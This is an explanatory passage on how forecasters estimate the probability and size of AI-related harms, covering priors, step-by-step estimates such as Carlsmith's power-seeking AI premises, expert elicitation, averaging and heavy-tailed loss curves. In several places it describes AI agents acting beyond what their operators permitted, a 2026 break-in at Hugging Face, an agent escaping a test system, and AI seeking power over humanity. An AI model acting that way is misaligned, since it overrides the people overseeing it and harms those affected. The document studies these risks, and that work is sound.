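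Their results also show when a response would have to start. Suppose each improvement doubles capability, and a company wants a 95% chance of installing safeguards, which take six months, before the explosion. It has to start while the expected wait for the next doubling is at least 2.8 months. That wait is 4.5 months at first, 3.4 after one doubling and 2.6 after two, so the company has to start before the second doubling, but the test can't confirm the acceleration until the ninth. If each improvement were 1% instead, the company could wait for the test and still have time. A company that doesn't know which kind of progress it faces would have to start before the data could show that the safeguards were necessary.

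## How can a probability be put on an event without precedent?

A company that must act before the data can confirm a break in a trend has to rely on a probability. An event that has never happened has no past frequency, so forecasters build its probability from several partial estimates. A hypothetical example is a single incident in a given year in which unauthorised action by AI agents causes at least $1 billion of direct damage. The inputs for this example are illustrations, not estimates of the real risk.

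### Making the event checkable

Researchers who measure forecasting accuracy generally need a clearly described event and a numerical probability, as *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* explains. "AI agents may soon cause serious damage" provides neither. Before anyone gives a number, the forecasters have to agree on the details:

- *Date.* The damage begins between 1 January and 31 December 2027.
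- *Threshold.* The loss is at least $1 billion in 2026 dollars. Repairs, stolen money and interrupted business count, but falls in share prices don't.
- *Cause.* The agents did something their operator had not permitted. An attack that criminals ordered their own agents to carry out doesn't count.
- *One incident.* The losses share a single cause and occur within 30 days.
- *Judge.* Three named insurance assessors rule by majority before July 2028. If they can't establish the cause or the loss, the answer is no.

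These choices can change the probability greatly. Counting attacks that criminals order might double it, although the world would be no more dangerous. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were acting outside their limits, so under this wording, whether a similar case counted would depend mainly on the size of the loss. The last rule makes "yes" slightly less likely, because a company could hide part of its losses.

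### Four years without an event

Suppose people have used AI agents widely for four years without such an incident. The observed frequency is zero, but a forecast of 0% would mean that the event is impossible. Laplace's rule of succession, which dates from the 18th century, avoids this. If an event has happened in *s* of *n* years, the probability for the next year is

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

With no events in four years, that is 1/6, or about 17%. The rule follows from a prior, which is an assumption about the yearly probability before seeing any data. Laplace's prior treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that gives more weight to values near the two ends, which leads to

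(*s* + ½) ÷ (*n* + 1)

This gives 10%. Both rules start at 50% when there are no data, and four years without the event are too few to outweigh that starting point.

| Years without an event | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 17% | 10% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The prior dominates because four years without an event are compatible with very different risks. If the true yearly probability were 1%, the chance of such a record would be 96%. At 10% it would be 66%, and at 17% it would still be 48%. Only very high risks look doubtful, such as 50% a year, at which the chance would be 6%.

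The choice of unit also matters. If the forecaster counts 48 quiet months instead of four quiet years, Laplace's rule gives almost 20% for the next twelve months, while the Jeffreys prior gives 10.5%. Counting use instead of time makes a bigger difference. If the number of agents doubles every year, the four years contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units of use, and the fifth year will contain 16. Laplace's rule then puts the chance of at least one event in the fifth year at 50%, the same as with no data.

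A wider reference class, such as all software incidents with losses on this scale, gives a more useful starting point. By common estimates, the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 and CrowdStrike's faulty software update of 2024 each cost well over $1 billion. If such incidents happen three times in ten years, or 0.3 times a year, and unauthorised agents cause one in 30 of them, the probability of an agent causing one next year is about 1%. The "one in 30" is a guess, but it is easier to debate than a prior that treats a 90% yearly risk as no less likely than a 1% risk.

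### Splitting the event into steps

Another approach is to list what has to happen for the event to occur and give each step a probability, supposing that all the earlier steps have happened. For the billion-dollar incident, a forecaster might write:

1. Companies give agents access to systems where an error could cost $1 billion: 90%.
2. An agent on such a system does something seriously harmful that nobody authorised: 60%.
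3. Its operators fail to stop it quickly: 20%.
4. The damage reaches $1 billion: 10%.

Multiplying these gives 1.1%, close to the 1% from the wider reference class. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since the same person made up both sets of numbers. The list is still useful because it shows where better information would help. For example, drills could measure how often operators stop an agent in time, and the result would replace the guess in step 3.

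The best-known estimate of this kind concerns a much larger disaster. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) used six premises to estimate the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks such as scientific research, make plans, and understand how power would help them. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters about the same premises, and Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives their median answers from May 2023. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

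| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
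| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, which destroys most of humanity's potential | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The final products, 5% and 0.2%, differ by a factor of about 25, but the two columns give similar chances of a trillion-dollar disaster, 14% and 10%. Estimating each premise separately shows that nearly all the disagreement is about what would happen afterwards. Carlsmith thought a world that had let things go so wrong might well fail to recover, whereas the superforecasters thought it would very probably recover. The last premise is also partly a question of values, as Carlsmith points out, so a good forecasting record is less relevant to it.

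Carlsmith had little confidence in his 5%. He wrote that the premises were too imprecise for real forecasting and that the result ranged from about 1% with low inputs to about 40% with high ones. He also wrote that his central estimate varied from 1% to 10% with his mood. By May 2022 he had raised the estimate to over 10%.

### Do long chains give answers that are too low?

Critics of this method argue that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes the estimate too low, an error they call the multiple-stage fallacy. It can happen in three ways.

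People may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability. If six steps each deserve 95%, their product is 74%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each 80% gets 26%. Forecasters may also leave out other routes to the same event. Carlsmith accepted that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises, and thought this might justify adding a percentage point or two.

The third problem is failing to update on the earlier steps when estimating the later ones. Suppose agents are equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that each of four steps towards a disaster has an 80% chance if they are hard to control and a 20% chance if they are easy. Each step considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying four of these gives 6%. But each step that happens is evidence that agents are hard to control, so the probabilities of the steps, each given the ones before it, are 50%, 68%,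 76% and 79%, which multiply to 21%. A forecaster who doesn't update will give an estimate that is too low by a factor of more than three.

The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, five times the 0.2% from multiplying their median answers. This looks like an example of the fallacy, but such a gap can appear even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two steps. The first gives 90% and 10%, the second 10% and 90%, and the third 10% and 10%. Their products are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median product is 9%. But the median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%.

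Carlsmith tested his result by compressing the argument into three premises, and again got about 5%. This was a weak test, since he already knew the first answer and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. He also noted that a short argument, or a direct guess, can hide conditions that must all hold.

TFD argues in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* that listing alternative routes can cause the opposite error. If a forecaster names ten independent routes to a disaster and gives each one 1% when it deserves 0.1%, the total comes to almost 10% instead of 1%. The estimate also depends heavily on whether the forecaster treats the disaster or its avoidance as requiring every step. If six steps have an 80% chance each, the disaster has a 26% chance when it requires all six, but a 74% chance when avoiding it requires all six.

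*A model-based approach to AI existential risk* reports a discussion in which participants thought Carlsmith's structure was biased towards optimism, because humanity survives if any single step fails. They did not want to replace it with a structure equally biased towards pessimism. They suggested giving evidence from outside the model, such as market interest rates, as much weight as the model's own result. For the billion-dollar incident, a forecaster could compare the chain's estimate with one from the wider reference class and investigate any large difference.

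### Weighting continuity and a break

Both 1% estimates for the incident assume that agents next year will be much like today's. A forecaster can allow for a structural break by estimating the risk separately for each regime, meaning a state of the world in which one process holds, and then weighting the results. Suppose there is an 85% chance that present trends continue, with a 1% risk of the incident, and a 15% chance of a break, with a 12% risk:

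0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 12% = 0.85% + 1.8% = 2.65%

The break contributes about two thirds of the total, although it is unlikely. A forecaster who considered only the most likely regime would report 1%. The result depends on two uncertain inputs, and their effects multiply.

| Chance of a break | Risk after a break: 4% | 12% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 15% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 5.4% |
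| 30% | 1.9% | 4.3% | 9.7% |

Forecasters can't use the historical rate of large technological jumps to estimate the chance of a break in AI trends, because that rate leaves out the smaller surprises that can disrupt an AI safety plan. They therefore have to estimate this chance mostly from recent changes in the pace of AI progress.

appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, an outlook for European decision-makers updated in August 2026, gives real weights of this kind. For the following 36 months, it puts a 5% probability on a plateau in AI capability, 50% on continued progress at the recent pace and 45% on acceleration, possibly with discontinuities. If the yearly risk of the incident were 0.5%, 1% and 12% in those three cases, the weighted total would be 5.9%. That is probably too high if the 12% is meant for an abrupt break, because the institute's third case also includes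 faster progress without one.

Separate estimates also help the forecaster respond to news. If a break becomes certain, the estimated probability of the incident rises at once from 2.65% to 12%, much as the biosecurity experts' estimate of epidemic risk rose when they supposed that AI matched expert virologists. If the incident happens before anyone knows whether a break has occurred, the probability of a break rises from 15% to 68%. But a year without an incident is only weak evidence against a break, lowering its probability from 15% to 13.6%.

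### When the argument itself is wrong

A weighted sum covers only the regimes on the forecaster's list, and the reasoning behind it may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that this matters most when a calculation gives a very low probability. Such a calculation gives the probability of the event on the supposition that the argument is sound. The full probability is

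P(event) = P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose engineers calculate a one-in-a-million yearly chance that an agent will escape from a sealed test system. Suppose also that there is a 0.1% chance their argument is flawed, and that if it is, the yearly chance of an escape is 1%. The case where the argument is sound adds almost exactly one in a million to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.01, or ten in a million, so the total is about eleven in a million. About 90% of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

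A 0.1% chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals make dose errors in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations, even though lives are at stake. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. None of these rates applies directly to risk estimates, but they make a one-in-a-billion chance of a mistake hard to believe.

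To make the chance of a flaw easier to judge, Ord and colleagues separate an argument's theory, its model and its calculations:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

If each of the three factors has a 99% chance of being good enough, the whole argument has a 97% chance. Checking the arithmetic helps only with the last factor, and even that can be difficult because some mistakes appear only under extreme conditions. A bug in a standard Java search program went unnoticed for nine years because it caused failures only on very large lists.

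Physicists faced this problem when critics asked whether the Large Hadron Collider at CERN could create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of an argument in physics. The figure may be right if the theory is right, but the remaining risk depends on how likely the theory is to be wrong and what would happen if it were.

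A mistake in the reasoning behind a moderate estimate could just as well mean the true risk is lower as higher. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind the 2.65% estimate is wrong. If the forecaster would then fall back on the 10% from the Jeffreys prior, the overall estimate rises to 3.4%. With a fallback of 1%, it drops to 2.5%. But a one-in-a-million estimate has almost no room to fall, so nearly any plausible fallback raises it.

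Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so the extra risk never disappears. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument can shrink it. If two safety arguments each have a 0.1% chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. This calculation doesn't apply to two arguments that rely on the same theory or the same test of an agent.

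### Asking several people

Many of these inputs are judgments, so an organisation usually asks several experts. Roger Cooke's "classical model", set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), gives more weight to experts who perform well on test questions whose answers are known to the organisers but not to the experts. For each quantity, an expert gives a low figure that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle figure, and a high figure that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should have about one true value below the low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure.

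Suppose one expert's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, and another's are 6, 4, 4 and 6. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly. It is 0.62 for the first expert and about one in 700,000 for the second, whose ranges are far too narrow. The method multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, so an expert can't earn a high weight by giving uselessly wide ones. The second expert would get almost no weight.

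Weighting experts by past performance makes sense only if their skill lasts. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, a study by Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu of two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, describes growing evidence that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. It is less clear that skill carries over from test questions to an event without precedent, since short-term accuracy in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament hardly correlated with views on long-run risk. Cooke's weights can therefore identify an expert whose ranges are too narrow, but they can't show who is right about AI agents.

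The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which Anca Hanea, Mark Burgman and colleagues developed, organises the discussion instead. Each expert first studies the question and privately gives a lowest, highest and best estimate. The group then sees all the estimates without names and discusses why they differ, without trying to agree. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically. In the billion-dollar case, the discussion might reveal that one person was counting attacks ordered by criminals. Keeping the second estimates private also reduces the pressure to follow a senior colleague.

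Good Judgment used a similar process for Carlsmith's premises, according to *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The superforecasters first worked alone, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform, and later updated their forecasts a final time.

Discussion doesn't always lead forecasters to agree. Morris (2023) reports in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about extinction from AI nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. One participant, commenting on Carlsmith's article, said that their group had hardly argued. If so, the lack of agreement doesn't show that good discussion would have failed to reduce the disagreement.

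### Asking about very small probabilities

Very small probabilities cause additional problems. Morris notes that people often treat an unlikely event as if its chance were zero, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it, so asking for an estimate changes it. It is also unclear whether forecasters can distinguish 0.001% from 0.000001%, a thousandfold difference.

There is better evidence that forecasters can distinguish between probabilities of a few percent. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and his colleagues found that rounding forecasts made them less accurate, and that precision helped most when the probabilities were very small. Friedman, quoted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, says the difference between 5% and 2% can matter for policy. So it is reasonable to ask whether the billion-dollar incident has a 1% or a 3% chance, but these findings don't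 show that anyone can tell one in a million from one in a billion.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned to test comparisons with familiar risks, such as whether an event is more or less likely than being struck by lightning. It also planned to use simulated worlds in which the true probability is known. A reader of Morris's article suggested asking for "1 in X" instead of a percentage, and having people choose the order of magnitude first. For the billion-dollar incident, they would choose between "1 in 10 to 1 in 100" and "1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000" before giving an exact figure.

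The same reader proposed checking whether a person's answers fit together. Someone who gives the incident a 1% chance, and gives 0.8% to an incident that starts at a bank, has implied that 80% of the risk comes from banks. They may want to change one of the answers after seeing this. Such checks can expose contradictions, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

### Three experts, two averages

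Suppose three experts give the incident probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 3.7%. Another common method averages their odds, which are *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*. Multiplying the three odds and taking the cube root gives the geometric mean:

(0.001001 × 0.010101 × 0.111111)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0104

Converting these odds back gives a probability of about 1.0%. The two methods use the same answers, but their results differ by a factor of more than three.

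| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 50% | 17% | 2.1% | 1% |

If one of three forecasters says 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean falls tenfold, while the arithmetic mean barely changes. This sensitivity is an advantage if the low forecaster has strong evidence, but a serious weakness if they can't judge such small numbers or have typed too many zeros. A single forecast of 0% would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasts were.

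*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean, partly because it keeps probabilities consistent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The arithmetic mean gives each event 33.3%, for a total of 100%, while the geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. A forecaster can rescale the figures, but then the probability of one event depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

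The arithmetic mean is also correct if one of the estimates is right and the forecaster has no idea which. For the same reason, it is the right way to combine regimes. Combining the 1% and 12% risks with a weighted geometric mean of odds would give 1.5% instead of 2.65% and understate the expected loss by nearly half.

The case for the geometric mean is stronger when experts are judging the same question with overlapping evidence. In a comment on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a reader describes a simulation in which experts observed a developing situation at different times. The geometric mean did better because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had looked later and knew more. Another commenter points out that if nine people give a lottery ticket a one-in-100-million chance of winning and a tenth says one in ten, the arithmetic mean is about 1%, while the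 geometric mean is a much more sensible one in 20 million or so.

In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared ways of combining about 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 questions on world politics. The geometric mean of odds did better than the arithmetic mean or the median. It did better still when they "extremized" it by raising the pooled odds to a power above 1, which moves the result further from 50%. But a power of 1.5 would reduce the three experts' 1% to about 0.1%. A rule that works on ordinary political questions could do great harm if it hid the risk of a disaster, and 69 questions provide little evidence about one-in-a-thousand events.

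The choice of average can change the headline result of an AI risk estimate. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argues that means are misleading when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and he says we are more likely than not to live in a world where the risk is below 3%. These figures describe the typical case, but a planner who wants to know the expected loss also has to count the worse ones. A 10% chance of living in a world with a 40% risk adds four percentage points to the mean risk, however low the risk is in the other worlds.

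For the three experts, the choice therefore depends on why they disagree. If each assumes a different regime, the arithmetic mean of 3.7% is right, provided the regimes are equally likely. If they agree about the regimes but judge the same evidence differently, 1% is easier to defend. A reader can't tell which case applies from the numbers alone, so the experts' reasons are worth recording too.

### From one year to ten

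The earlier calculation for technological jumps also converts a constant yearly risk into a ten-year one, if the years are independent. A yearly risk of 1% becomes 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, over ten years, and 2.65% becomes 23.5%. Multiplying by ten works only for small risks. At 12% a year, it would give 120% instead of the correct 72%. Conversely, a ten-year probability *P* corresponds to a yearly risk of 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/10), so 20% over ten years is about 2.2% a year.

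However, 23.5% is too high if the 2.65% comes from two lasting regimes. Suppose the world is already in one of them and stays there for the whole decade. The ten-year risk is then

0.85 × (1 − 0.99^10) + 0.15 × (1 − 0.88^10) ≈ 19%

The total is lower because the high-risk years all fall in the same 15% of possible worlds, where a second or third incident doesn't raise the chance of having at least one. Converting this 19% back to an annual risk with the simple formula gives 2.1%, which understates the first year's risk of 2.65%.

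A rising risk causes a larger error in the other direction. If the risk starts at 1% and grows by a quarter every year, it reaches about 7.5% in the tenth year, and the ten-year total is 29%, three times the total for a constant 1%. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% by 2070 comes to about 0.1% a year if spread evenly over 49 years, but his first premise requires AI systems that did not exist in 2021, so he can't have expected the risk to be as high in the first years as in the later ones.

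## How can the size of the harm be estimated?

A forecast of a 1% yearly chance of an incident costing at least $1 billion leaves the size of the loss open, because "at least $1 billion" also covers $100 billion. Multiplying 1% by $1 billion gives an expected loss of $10 million a year, which is correct only if every such incident costs exactly $1 billion.

An average can also obscure the possibility of a severe loss. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, asked its members about possible losses from AI. In one scenario, an AI malfunction shuts down a client's systems. Over a third of respondents thought the loss might be about 15% of a typical policy's limit, while a quarter thought it might reach the full limit. The association converted the answers into an average score of 2.87 out of 5, which it labelled "minor". An insurer that prepared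 only for a minor loss would not be ready for a full-limit loss. However, each scenario received at most 19 responses, so no more than five people expected a loss that large. The survey also measured losses as a share of policy limits, so it left out any harm above the limit or to people without insurance.

### The chance of exceeding each level of loss

An exceedance curve shows the probability that a loss will exceed each of a range of amounts. To build one, an analyst simulates a year by drawing a random number of incidents and a random loss for each, then records the largest loss. After 100,000 simulated years, the share in which the largest loss exceeded $1 billion is the estimated yearly chance of a loss that size. Insurers often draw a second curve for the year's total loss, since several medium-sized incidents can cost as much as one large one.

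The result depends heavily on the distribution of losses. A common choice for heavy-tailed losses is the Pareto distribution, in which

P(loss > *x*) = (minimum loss ÷ *x*)^*α*

The tail exponent *α* determines how quickly large losses become rare, and a lower exponent means a heavier tail. Suppose the analyst counts only incidents that cost at least $10 million and can't tell whether the exponent is 1.5 or 1.1.

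| | *α* = 1.5 | *α* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $16 million | $19 million |
| Mean loss | $30 million | $110 million |
| Loss that one incident in 1,000 exceeds | $1 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Share of the expected loss from incidents above $1 billion | 10% | 63% |

A typical incident looks almost the same in both cases, but the mean is nearly four times as high with the heavier tail. Most of that mean comes from the 0.6% of incidents that cost over $1 billion. If ten incidents of at least $10 million happen in an average year, the exceedance curves are:

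| Largest loss in the year exceeds | *α* = 1.5 | *α* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 27% | 55% |
| $1 billion | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| $10 billion | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| $100 billion | 0.001% | 0.04% |

If losses follow a Pareto distribution, the average loss above any threshold is a fixed multiple of that threshold, three times at an exponent of 1.5 and 11 times at 1.1. A 1% annual chance of losing at least $1 billion therefore means an expected loss of $30 million a year at an exponent of 1.5, or $110 million at 1.1. Treating every such loss as exactly $1 billion would give only $10 million.

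With a very heavy tail, the mean also depends on the largest possible loss. If no incident can cost more than $1 trillion, the mean at an exponent of 1.1 falls from $110 million to $78 million, but the mean at 1.5 barely changes. At an exponent of 1 or below, the mean is infinite unless the analyst sets such a limit.

### Why a few past losses can't settle the exponent

Suppose an insurer has records of 20 losses and estimates an exponent of 1.3. The 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.9, which includes both exponents in the tables and some for which the mean loss is infinite. Narrowing the interval to between 1.1 and 1.5 would need records of about 160 losses. The largest of 20 losses would typically be about $95 million if the exponent were 1.5 and $216 million if it were 1.1, but either amount would be unsurprising under the other exponent. Even with an exponent of 1.1, there is an 88%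 chance that none of the 20 losses exceeds $1 billion.

The analyst can also choose the wrong kind of distribution. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) model catastrophic AI losses as a random number of events with a random loss from each. In their simplest example, the losses follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. With a mean of $30 million, the chance that a loss exceeds $1 billion is about three in a quadrillion, compared with one in a thousand for the Pareto distribution with the same mean.

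More data would help only if future losses came from the same process as past ones. Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of judging future risks only by past experience. Insurers can't yet judge AI risks with much confidence even from past experience. The Lloyd's Market Association ran its survey because the market had no claims data.

### Reasonable worst cases and insurers' scenarios

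Governments often avoid the problem of the tail by choosing one severe scenario for each risk. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) calls this the reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of a risk once highly unlikely extremes are excluded. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill, and the government estimates a 5% to 25% chance of this over five years. According to a government paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), using such a scenario for every risk stops officials from comparing the best case of one with the worst case of another.

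A scenario like this gives emergency services something definite to prepare for, but it is one point on an exceedance curve. If a loss of at least $1 billion has a 1% chance, the chance of a loss of at least $100 billion is 0.001% with a power-law exponent of 1.5 and 0.006% with an exponent of 1.1. Excluding the extremes also leaves out the part of the curve that can contribute most of the expected loss.

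The UK government classes AI itself as a "chronic" risk, one that erodes security or the economy over many years, and assesses it by a different method from the one it uses for sudden emergencies such as cyberattacks. Officials must also consider how AI could worsen those emergencies. Both methods could still miss a sudden AI disaster that resembles none of the listed emergencies.

Insurers use set scenarios too. Lloyd's requires its member syndicates to estimate their losses from events such as an aircraft collision. For 2026 it removed the caps on liability losses from that scenario and let syndicates make their own estimates. In 2024 the US government's terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind, so each insurer could work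 out which of its clients were in the affected area.

Carpenter and colleagues want to do the same for AI. One team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. These estimates would guide the next round of scenarios. Keeping the teams separate should help, because someone who has spent weeks making a disaster plausible is poorly placed to judge how likely it is. However, the estimates would still leave out any disaster that the first team didn't think of.

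### From a ransomware gang to an expected loss

Quantitative risk models break a scenario into factors that experts can estimate separately. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models, in a project led by the non-profit SaferAI. One of them concerns criminal groups of about ten people who break into medium-sized companies through flaws in their public-facing software, steal data, encrypt files and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues first estimated the yearly loss without help from AI:

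1. *Number of groups.* They assumed that about 700 ransomware affiliates exist worldwide and that about 200 of these are groups of the right size. Successive estimates of how many attack medium-sized companies, both steal and encrypt data, and get in through software flaws reduced the number to ten.
2. *Attempts.* Three rough calculations gave 150, 350 and 400 attempts per group per year. They chose 200, giving most weight to the first, which reflects how much work ten people can do.
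3. *Chance of success.* An attack has to pass nine uncertain stages, from getting into the network (60%) to encrypting the files (80%). Multiplying all nine probabilities gives 6.4%.
4. *Loss per successful attack.* About 30% of victims pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so the expected payment is $165,000. Recovery costs another $650,000, for a total of about $0.8 million.

The expected loss is then

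10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

This calculation multiplies the most likely value of each factor, which gives too low an answer when the high values are further from the most likely value than the low ones are. For example, the plausible number of groups ranges from 1 to 40, and the most likely number is 10. A standard approximation for the mean, (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) ÷ 6, gives 13.5 groups. Using 13.5 instead of 10 would alone raise the total to about $138 million. For their main results, Murray and colleagues therefore drew each factor from a distribution thousands of times.

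To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve security tasks of a given difficulty. The experts answered only for the ransomware scenario. For the others, the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts. When tested on the ransomware scenario, the model's answers implied much smaller increases in risk than the human answers did, in some cases less than a tenth as large.

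For a model that could solve every task in the two benchmarks used, the simulated experts' answers gave a wide 90% range for the average yearly loss, from $30 million to $2.9 billion. Because the range describes uncertainty about an average, it isn't an exceedance curve. The baseline calculation has 128 successful attacks a year at about $0.8 million each, and nothing in it could produce a single loss of $1 billion. Murray and colleagues accept that damage per attack is probably heavy-tailed and suggest modelling the tail separately. They also advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

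The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), proposes the same approach for biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Those areas have far fewer past cases to supply a baseline than ransomware does.

### What makes AI losses hard to bound

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million through an AI failure. If the failures are independent, about ten companies suffer one in an average year, and the chance that more than 20 do is below 0.2%. If all the companies use the same model and it can only fail everywhere at once, there is a 1% chance each year of losing $10 billion. The expected yearly loss is $100 million in both cases, but the second might bankrupt an insurer that could easily survive the first.

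Insurance specialists disagree about this danger. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, warns that flaws in widely used models could cause simultaneous, fast-spreading losses across industries (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). Analysts at Guy Carpenter, another reinsurance broker, argued at a meeting covered by Actuarial Review that AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure catastrophe modellers usually worry about, although it will probably make cyber incidents more frequent and severe. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 showed that shared software can fail in many places at once without AI. But a company that runs a model on its own servers may be able to withdraw a faulty version everywhere just as quickly.

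Speed affects the tail directly. Suppose an incident has already cost $10 million, its cost doubles every hour, and operators have the same chance of stopping it in any given minute. The final losses then follow a Pareto distribution, with

*α* = doubling time of the loss ÷ time in which operators stop half of the incidents

If operators stop half of the incidents within 40 minutes, the exponent is 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 and the mean loss is $30 million. If they take 55 minutes, the exponent is about 1.1 and the mean is roughly $110 million or more. At 60 minutes, the mean has no limit unless something else stops the damage. Faster agents have the same effect as slower operators. If the loss doubles every 44 minutes and operators still take 40, the exponent is also 1.1. A modest, smooth gain in speed can therefore greatly increase the expected loss. The tail may be thinner than this because large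 losses are easier to notice, or heavier if agents work together, as hundreds did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

Irreversible harm is even harder to plot on a curve measured in dollars. A company can restore its files from a backup, but it can't take back data that criminals have copied, and money can't undo a death. Analysts can plot deaths on a separate curve instead of converting them into money. For a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers, even the expected loss is a doubtful guide, because there would be no better years afterward to offset the loss.

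### Cox's case against risk matrices

Many organisations reduce probability and impact to a coloured grid. The UK register uses five levels of each. Its likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. These cover two years for malicious risks and five years for others, so a 5% chance is about 2.5% a year for a cyberattack but 1% a year for a flood, although the grid shows them as equally likely.

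The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that matrices have deeper mathematical faults. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, often less than 10%. One reason is that a single cell can contain very different risks. Suppose one impact band runs from $100 million to $1 billion. A 1.1% chance of losing $110 million and a 4.9% chance of losing $990 million could then share a cell, though the second has 40 times the expected loss.

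A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. A 0.9% chance of losing $900 million falls in a lower likelihood band than the 1.1% chance of losing $110 million, but its expected loss is nearly seven times as high. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof, notes that a random ranking can be better than the matrix's if the more probable risks tend to have smaller impacts. Heavy-tailed losses fit this pattern because the largest are also the rarest.

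Multiplying the scores adds another error. The Lloyd's Market Association multiplied its scores for viability and magnitude, so a risk scoring 5 and 1 gets 5 points ("low"), while one scoring 3 and 3 gets 9 ("moderate"). But if each step on either scale stood for a fivefold increase, the two risks would have the same expected loss. Adding the scores would then correctly rank them as equal, with 6 points each.

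*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) acknowledges why matrices remain popular: they are simple, and people turn to them when they have little data. But an exceedance curve doesn't need much more information. Experts can estimate the yearly chance of exceeding just three or four levels of loss, as in this invented comparison:

| Loss exceeds | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
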